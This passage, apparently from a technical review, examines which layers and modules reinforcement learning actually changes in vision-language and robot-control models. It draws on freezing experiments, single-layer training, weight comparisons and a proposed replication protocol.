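A mixture of easy and hard questions with the same average would make it higher. With so few questions in a batch, some steps would have no reward signal and others would depend on a single question.

The gain used as the denominator of the surviving share is also uncertain. An 8-point rise in reasoning, from 26 to 34, has a standard error of about 6.5 points if the scores are independent. All four trained models beat the cold-start model on both vision-to-reasoning and reasoning, which makes a real gain more likely, but they share one baseline that could be low by chance. The table doesn't show the loss that Li and colleagues' conclusion requires, but given this uncertainty, it is also only weak evidence that the late layers are unnecessary.

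It is also unclear which layers they froze. The paper gives boundaries only for a 28-layer backbone, but the 3B model has 36 layers. If the training script reused those boundaries, "late" meant layers 19 to 27, and the last eight layers remained trainable in every run. Readers can't easily check this because the xirui-li repository doesn't list its own script for this experiment and refers to OpenMMReasoner instead.

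A fuller version of the experiment would also train each third of the layers alone. Each third can be trainable or frozen, which gives eight combinations. Li and colleagues ran the four with at most one third frozen, and the cold-start model stands in for the one with everything frozen. The three missing runs would test whether training any single third is sufficient for the gain. If training only the mid layers gave the full gain and training only the late layers gave none, that would be much better evidence of where the gain arises than anything in the present table.

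### One layer at a time in text models

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested training only one layer in seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 language models, using GRPO and two related algorithms on mathematics, programming and tasks in which the model acts over several steps. Training a single layer recovered most of the gain from training the whole model, and sometimes exceeded it. The best layers were in the middle of the model, and layers near the input or output contributed much less. The ranking of layers was similar across tasks, algorithms and the two model families.

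This is the closest evidence for GRPO, but the models process only text. A middle layer might be the best one to train for algebra but not for using diagrams.

### One layer of a robot-control model

Jia and colleagues applied the single-layer test to π0.5, a robot-control model that takes images as input. The model has a language backbone, which processes the camera images and the instruction, and an action expert, each with 18 layers. Action tokens can attend to the backbone's tokens, but not the other way round.

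They chose five tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, on which the model initially succeeded 40 to 60% of the time. For each task, they trained each of the 36 layers alone, with three random seeds. Each final success rate is the average over the last three evaluations of each seed, with 50 attempts per evaluation, or 450 attempts in total.

Layer 14 of the action expert, counting from zero, matched full training on all five tasks and did better on three. Several nearby layers, particularly 13 to 16, did about as well. On one of the tasks, number 79, the results for the two parts of the model were very different:

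| Layer trained alone | Worst layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| In the action expert | 88.00% | 95.33% |
| In the language backbone | 48.67% | 92.89% |

The choice of layer matters little in the action expert. If all 18 layers had the same true success rate of about 92%, the best and worst would still typically differ by nearly 5 points because of the limited number of attempts, and differences between seeds would add to that. In the backbone, the best and worst layers differ by 44 points, far too much to be chance. The backbone's best layer still comes close to the action expert's best, so training a single layer can work in either part of the model.

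If training any one of several layers is enough, no single layer is necessary, and the same was true of the parts of layer 14. Jia and colleagues trained only its attention, only its feed-forward part or only its normalization, which in this model depends on the stage of action generation. All three versions reached 99.11% to 99.78% on one task and came within 3.56 points of training the whole layer on another. As described earlier, attention also shifted in later layers that had stayed frozen, so changing one layer can change much of the computation after it.

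The result also held for two other robot-control models, although Jia and colleagues tested only one late layer in each. Layer 27 of MolmoAct2's 36-layer action expert holds 0.38% of the weights that full training updates, and training it alone was competitive with full training on all five tasks. In GR00T-N1.6, layer 26 of 32 holds 1.83% of the weights, and training it alone did about as well as full training on four tasks and much better on the fifth. These tests show that training a late layer can be sufficient, but not that late layers are better than early ones.

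On a real robot, π0.5 with only layer 14 trained succeeded in all 30 attempts at each of three tasks: putting scissors in a box, inserting a screw and cutting open a carton. The fully trained model did the same, while the model before reinforcement learning succeeded 14, 21 and 13 times. Because both methods scored 100%, the test can't distinguish them. A model that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row.

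These experiments also train a separate model for each task. Learning to close one drawer reliably may take much less capacity than learning to answer thousands of different questions about diagrams.

### Why the robot result may not apply to GRPO

Jia and colleagues trained their models with a method from Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, which uses two small networks alongside the robot-control model. A critic estimates how likely an action is to lead to success, and an edit policy makes limited adjustments to proposed actions. In the simulated experiments with π0.5, the procedure is:

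1. The model proposes eight sequences of ten actions.
2. The edit policy adjusts each sequence to raise the critic's estimate.
3. The critic picks the best of the 16 original and adjusted sequences, and the robot carries it out.
4. The program stores the actions and their outcome.
5. The model learns to reproduce stored actions, while the critic and the edit policy learn from the rewards.

For step 5, the program mixes a stored action a with random noise ε and trains the model to predict the difference between them. With v for the model's prediction, o for the images, instruction and robot state, and τ for the proportion of noise, the loss is

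L = ‖v(x, τ, o) − (ε − a)‖², where x = (1 − τ)a + τε

Suppose the stored action is 1, the noise is 3 and τ is 0.25. The model receives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 and should predict 3 − 1 = 2. Once it has learned to predict such differences, it can start from pure noise and work back to an action.

With this formula, the model only imitates the actions that the critic selects, as in SFT. The formula contains no reward term, so the reward influences the model only through the critic's selection. GRPO instead multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, which is negative for poor answers. Dong and colleagues designed the method so that the edit policy can learn without sending gradients through the large model. Imitating slightly improved versions of the model's own actions may be easier for a single layer than learning from GRPO's signal.

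The critic and edit policy also keep learning when most of the model is frozen, so some of the improvement could come from them. Jia and colleagues checked this by running the trained model without either. Its success rate still improved during training on all five tasks, and on task 79 it finally about matched the complete system, so the layer itself had learned something useful. A run with the whole robot-control model frozen would show how much the critic and edit policy achieve alone. On the real robot, two other methods that freeze the whole model averaged 78% and 82%, but they also differ in other ways.

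Whether layers can be frozen also depends on the model's structure. π0.5 can leave its backbone unchanged because a separate component produces the movements. *MAPS* (2025) reports supervised experiments with a robot-control model whose language layers produce the actions directly. Freezing those layers reduced success almost to zero on one benchmark and by up to 60% on LIBERO. Freezing only the early ones improved performance in unfamiliar situations by 1 to 3%, but some choices of frozen layers helped on one benchmark and hurt on another.

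### Where a model can learn and where it does learn

Even when training one layer alone can produce the whole gain, ordinary training may produce it through changes in other layers. In the two-layer example, A can learn to double x by itself, but ordinary training divides the change equally between A and B. The success of training only layer 14 of the action expert therefore doesn't show that full training of π0.5 acts mainly on that layer.

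The text studies show the same contrast. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning spreads its changes almost evenly over the layers, while Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the middle layers are the most useful to train alone. The studies used different sets of models, but their findings are compatible, because training can change every layer even when changing only some of them could be enough.

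The size of a weight change may still help a developer decide what to train. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) found that layers and modules contribute very unevenly when GRPO trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Choosing modules by how much their weights had changed gave better results than treating them all alike. But large weight changes were a poor guide in Lee and colleagues' copying experiments with text models.

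Testing how far the two kinds of location agree in a vision-language model would take two measurements for every layer. The first is the share of the gain that appears when only that layer is trained. The second is the share that disappears when that layer of the fully trained model is restored to its weights from before training. For layer A in the example, these are 100% and 59%. The second measurement needs no training and can be done with the public 7B checkpoints. The first would take at least 28 training runs per recipe, and about three times as many with repeats.

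## Whether the location is the same in other models

Almost everything known about where reinforcement learning changes a vision-language model comes from Qwen models. The main experiments that looked inside such a model for its effects are:

| Study | Models | Training | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and probably 3B for the freezing test | SFT, then GRPO or GSPO | Mathematics and questions about images |
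| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3-VL-4B | GRPO without a cold start | Games and indoor navigation |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and image encoders joined to Qwen2.5 | DPO or GRPO, compared with SFT | General questions about images |
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO and RECAP | Visual reasoning |
| *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* | InternVL2.5-38B, InternVL3.0-38B | Reinforcement learning with the encoder frozen or trainable | Long reasoning about images |

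The two InternVL models also use Qwen2.5 as their language backbone, which makes the list even less varied. Kang and colleagues mapped attention heads in two further models, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but these also use Qwen language models (Qwen2.5 and Qwen2, respectively).

The newer *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, using small matrices added to the backbone, and then copies the trained model's final layers into the original, varying how many it copies. This is a useful addition to the hybrids that Li and colleagues built, but it doesn't test another model family either.

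### Three recipes from one base model

Li and colleagues treat the effects that OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1 share as what reinforcement learning does consistently. But all three start from the same base model, so the shared effects may come from that model. In text models, Zhu and colleagues found that runs from one base tend to change the same weights even when the data and algorithms differ. In vision-language models, Kang and colleagues ranked attention heads by their importance for returning to the image, and found that the rankings from independently trained checkpoints had a correlation of at least 0.74. They attribute this agreement to the architecture and the data, since a single training run could not explain it.

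A simple calculation shows why more recipes on the same base would help so little. Let the depth of the main change run from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last layer). Suppose it varies between base models with a standard deviation of s, and between recipes on one base with a standard deviation of r. If we average n recipes on a single base and use the result as an estimate for models in general, then

standard error = √(s² + r²/n)

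With invented values of s = 0.20 and r = 0.05, the standard error is 0.202 for three recipes on one base model and 0.201 for ten. Using one recipe on each of three base models would reduce it to √((s² + r²)/3) = 0.119. Estimating the real s would require several base models.

The objection also has limits, because the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found concerns which weights change within a matrix. Two runs could change the same rows of every matrix and still get their gains from different layers. Zhu and colleagues also found striped patterns of change in Llama and Mistral text models, so reinforcement learning may leave similar patterns in several model families. This doesn't show whether the changes that matter are at the same depth.

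### Layer 20 may do different work in another model

Even if reinforcement learning improved the same function in every model, that function could be in different layers. In Nepal and colleagues' tests on text models, for example, the most important layers for mathematics were at a relative depth of 23/27 = 0.85 in Qwen, and at 15/31 = 0.48 and 18/31 = 0.58 in Llama. The Qwen layer is in the last third of the model, while both Llama layers are in the middle third. A claim that reinforcement learning acts on "late" layers could therefore be right for Qwen and wrong for Llama, even if it improved calculation in both.

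Models with the same number of layers can also use them differently. *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (2026) compares vision-language models built on three generations of Llama, each with 32 layers. Given identical inputs, the three models' activations differ in size and in how abruptly they change from one layer to the next.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds the layers where adding a concept's vector to the hidden state steers the model best, and plots them separately for Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. For specific entities, it finds two peaks, at layers 19 and 33, which a single label such as "recognition layer" would hide. Simple semantic categories don't explain which entities belong to which peak.

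Some parts seem to recur across models. *Gaze Heads* (2026) looks for attention heads whose attention shifts to whichever part of the picture the model is describing, and finds comparable sets in models from 2 to 32 billion parameters and in several other architectures. This is a reason to expect similar mechanisms elsewhere, but researchers still have to find their layers separately in each model.

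### Extra attention to the image in LLaVA and Gemma

Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained version of their attention constant on Qwen3-VL-4B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the constant, followed by the number of additional correct answers:

| Model | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.2 → 53.3 (20) | 90.6 → 92.2 (3) | 37.9 → 39.3 (2) |
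| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 41.7 → 44.4 (5) | 73.3 → 73.9 (1) | 22.9 → 24.3 (2) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.4 → 27.2 (5) | 90.0 → 91.7 (3) | 10.7 → 13.6 (4) |

The researchers didn't train any of these models with their reinforcement learning method, so the table can't show what such training changes in LLaVA or Gemma. At most, it shows that shifting attention towards the image can help in those models too.

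Even that is uncertain outside Qwen. If we treat the scores as independent, Qwen3-VL's 11.1-point gain in FrozenLake is about twice its standard error. The gains for LLaVA and Gemma amount to between one and five images, well within sampling error. All nine changes are positive, but this is unsurprising because the constant started at zero, where it has no effect, and training moved it only to improve answers to the same kind of question. A fairer test would train a second constant on a random selection of tokens and compare the gains.

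For Qwen3-VL in FrozenLake, the constant did slightly better than reinforcement learning, which reached 51.9%. That doesn't mean reinforcement learning works by increasing attention, because the constant was fitted on labelled pictures for counting holes, while GRPO rewarded the model for crossing the ice.

### Why an attention map could miss a change in PaliGemma

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied how models choose between the image and prior knowledge when answering a question. For instance, they showed a model a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. The second question requires the model to ignore the picture. They studied five models from three families: Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B), LLaVA-NeXT (7B) and PaliGemma (3B and 10B).

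They kept the image fixed and copied the outputs of individual attention heads between runs with the two questions. In each model, 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads strongly affected the choice, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Turning off the heads that promoted the switch changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on memory, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers based on the image.

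Those heads worked differently across the model families. In Qwen and LLaVA, the heads' attention to the image was 19 to 24 percentage points higher when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, attention to the image was high for both questions and hardly changed. Its heads attended to much the same tokens for both questions but took different information from them.

Both are possible because a head's output depends on two things. If aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ is its value, the image contributes

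c = Σ aᵢvᵢ, summed over the image tokens

Suppose the values all push the answer towards "blue" with a strength of 1, and half of the attention goes to the image. The image's contribution is then 0.5. It could rise to 0.7 because attention rises to 0.7, or because the values' strength rises to 1.4 while attention stays at 0.5. An attention map would show only the first change.

A likely reason for the difference is that PaliGemma lets image tokens attend to the question, so the question can change their values. In Qwen and LLaVA, the question can't affect image tokens that come before it.

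But reinforcement learning changes the weights that produce the values, so it could alter the values in any of these models. Even in Qwen, an unchanged attention map would be weak evidence that nothing had changed, and in PaliGemma the map might not show the main effect. To check, one could measure c before and after reinforcement learning, then copy the head outputs from one checkpoint to the other and see whether the answers change.

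Lietzow and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that the choice between image and memory happens at similar depths in different model families, but the layers involved span a wide range of 7 to 16 layers per model.

### A change in the middle and a decision near the end

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied text models during GRPO training on Tic-Tac-Toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could calculate the best move in each and check what the hidden states contained. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-1B, starting from the instruction-tuned versions without a cold start.

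In the 1.5B Qwen model, they found the largest reorganisation around layer 12 of 28. They used a sparse autoencoder to process the hidden states, drew a two-dimensional map of the results, and measured how well the map's main axis separated different kinds of position. Their measure, F, compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

| Groups of positions | F at layer 12 before GRPO | F at layer 12 after GRPO |
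|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |

They conclude that GRPO makes information already in the prompt more prominent without teaching the model new strategic concepts. Probes on the original hidden states support this, because they already identified the turn and the stage of the game perfectly before training, and their accuracy on strategic situations hardly changed afterward.

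The evidence for layer 12 is weaker. If one direction of the map separates positions by turn and the other by stage, F depends on which direction counts as the main axis. A swap would make one F value fall sharply and the other rise sharply, even if the hidden states had changed little. After training, F for the stage of the game also varies suspiciously between neighbouring layers. It is 2,330 at layer 12, 412 at layer 13 and 1,278 at layer 14, although each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives. Nagar and Tan report this reorganisation only for the 1.5B Qwen model, whereas the probe results also hold for Llama.

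One experiment tested where the model chooses its move, using 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. The hidden state at the answer position was copied from the first board in each pair to the second. At layer 25, this switched the answer on the second board to the first board's best move in 66 pairs. The model gave that move in 10 pairs without copying and in 12 when the hidden state came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

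This separates the layer that training reorganised most from the layer where the decision is available for output. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning put the decision there. Any model that produces its answer at the last layer must move the decision to the answer position at some point, so the same test needs to be run on the model before GRPO.

### Robot models and the effect of the sampling schedule

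The most extensive evidence from other architectures comes from robot-control models. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared weights before and after training in π0.5, two versions of GR00T, and SmolVLA. Most of its runs used PPO.

At each step from random noise to an action, the action expert receives a number called the denoising timestep, which shows how far the process has gone. In π0.5 and GR00T, small networks that Oh and colleagues call Timestep Modules convert this number into vectors that scale and shift the hidden states throughout the action expert. The vectors depend only on the timestep, so they are the same for every image and instruction.

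In π0.5, both imitation and reinforcement learning changed 70% to 95% of the weights in these modules, but less than 5% of the attention and feed-forward weights. Reinforcement learning's updates to these modules were more concentrated, with 6 to 30 directions holding 95% of an update's energy, compared with 250 to 650 for imitation.

To find out where the gain was, they started from the RL model and restored the original weights in either the attention and feed-forward layers or the Timestep Modules. The table gives success rates in percent:

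| Model and benchmark | Before RL | After RL | Only Timestep Modules keep RL weights | Only attention and feed-forward layers keep RL weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 90.5 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 49.4 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 54.6 |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 62.7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4 | 90.3 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
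| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

On ManiSkill, the Timestep Modules alone keep 97% of π0.5's gain, although they make up 28% of the action expert. This result is much clearer than any of the layer results for Qwen2.5-VL.

The pattern is different in GR00T. In N1.5, the Timestep Modules alone keep 19% of the gain and the other layers alone keep 10%, so most of the gain requires the trained weights in both. In N1.6, either set alone keeps at least 96%, so one set is enough. Neither result supports placing the gain only in the Timestep Modules.

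Oh and colleagues then ran a control that changes how we should interpret the low-rank updates. Ordinary imitation trains the model on timesteps from the whole range between 0 and 1, while reinforcement learning trains it only on the few timesteps that the robot uses when it acts. When they trained π0.5 by imitation on those same few timesteps, the updates were again low-rank and responded most strongly near the timesteps used in training.

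The mathematics explains why. Let c be the vector that represents a timestep, and suppose the module multiplies it by a matrix W. Each training example changes W by a multiple of

g cᵀ

where g is the gradient at the module's output. If training uses only five timesteps, there are only five different vectors c. With simple gradient descent and fixed vectors, the total update can have at most five directions, whatever the rewards were. If the vectors for two timesteps are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, training on those two can never change the third column of W. Real updates can have more directions because the vectors also change during training and the optimizer rescales the gradients.

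The low rank therefore comes mainly from the sampling schedule. Comparing reinforcement learning only with ordinary imitation would have made it look like an effect of the reward. However, the control doesn't explain why most of π0.5's gain is in these modules. Testing that would also require restoring parts of the model trained by imitation on the fixed timesteps.

The schedule may not fully explain the low rank either. Oh and colleagues examined image and video generators trained with reinforcement learning and concluded that the low-rank pattern is specific to robot policies, although their appendix lists some low-rank timestep updates in image models.

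The steeper singular-value curves that Li and colleagues report need a similar control, because SFT and reinforcement learning trained the model on different answers. An SFT run on the correct answers from the reinforcement learning run would show whether the steeper curves come from the reward or the text of the answers.

### The missing tests

In Li and colleagues' survey, no non-Qwen recipe released every checkpoint. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) does compare training methods in another vision-language family, InternVL3. It trains models with SFT, DPO and two related methods, then tests whether they refuse to answer when the image doesn't contain enough information. On 900 test cases without an added instruction, the 8B model still answered 9.7% after SFT and 68.9% after DPO. Comparing weights and layers could show where this difference comes from, but InternVL3-8B still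 has a Qwen backbone.

Reinforcement learning without a cold start has been partly studied. Zhang and colleagues started directly from the released Qwen models, but they measured only probes and attention. Perception-R1, APO and PAPO have public checkpoints, so researchers could fill this gap by comparing their weights and copying their layers, without training a new model. However, these recipes also start from Qwen-VL.

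No comparable layer study exists for a mixture-of-experts vision-language model. In this design, each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Reinforcement learning could change the experts or only the router's choices, so a hybrid experiment should copy the experts and the router separately. Zhu and colleagues include one text model of this kind, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which 91.7% of the weights stayed the same after GRPO. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to vision-language models of increasing size, including a mixture-of-experts model, but its comparison by size covers how well the models perform, not where they changed.

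Outsiders can't run methods that require hidden states or parameters on frontier models with closed weights. If a developer offered the versions from before and after reinforcement learning, outsiders could compare their test scores, but only the developer could find out which layers changed.

### A minimal replication protocol

A first test could use Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, which have similar sizes but language backbones from different developers.

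1. Train both models with GRPO on the same questions, without a cold start and with the encoder trainable. Use three random seeds for each.
2. For each run, make a control by training the original model with SFT on the correct answers sampled during GRPO. Match the learning rate and the number of updates. This gives 12 runs in total.
3. Save the starting and final weights in 32-bit precision, and measure the size and concentration of the update in every layer.
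4. Map the layers of both original models with the same image-swapping and layer-skipping tests, allowing full-length answers.
5. Copy blocks covering a quarter of the backbone from each trained model into its original, starting at every possible layer. Then copy the original blocks back into the trained model.
6. Test every hybrid on at least 1,000 unseen questions, with images and with text descriptions, and publish the individual answers.
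7. Use half of the questions to choose the block with the largest gain, and the other half to measure that gain. Record the block's depth on the scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers should decide before training how close two depths must be to count as the same, taking the variation between seeds into account. If no block gives a clear gain, the experiment hasn't found a location to compare. Otherwise, the main outcomes would be:

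| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| GRPO and its SFT control have the same best depth | The sampled answers are enough to produce the location, without GRPO's use of the reward |
| GRPO differs from the control, and the two models have different best depths | The location depends on the base model |
| GRPO differs from the control, and the two models have the same best depth | The location may be a more general effect of reinforcement learning, so a third model family is worth testing |
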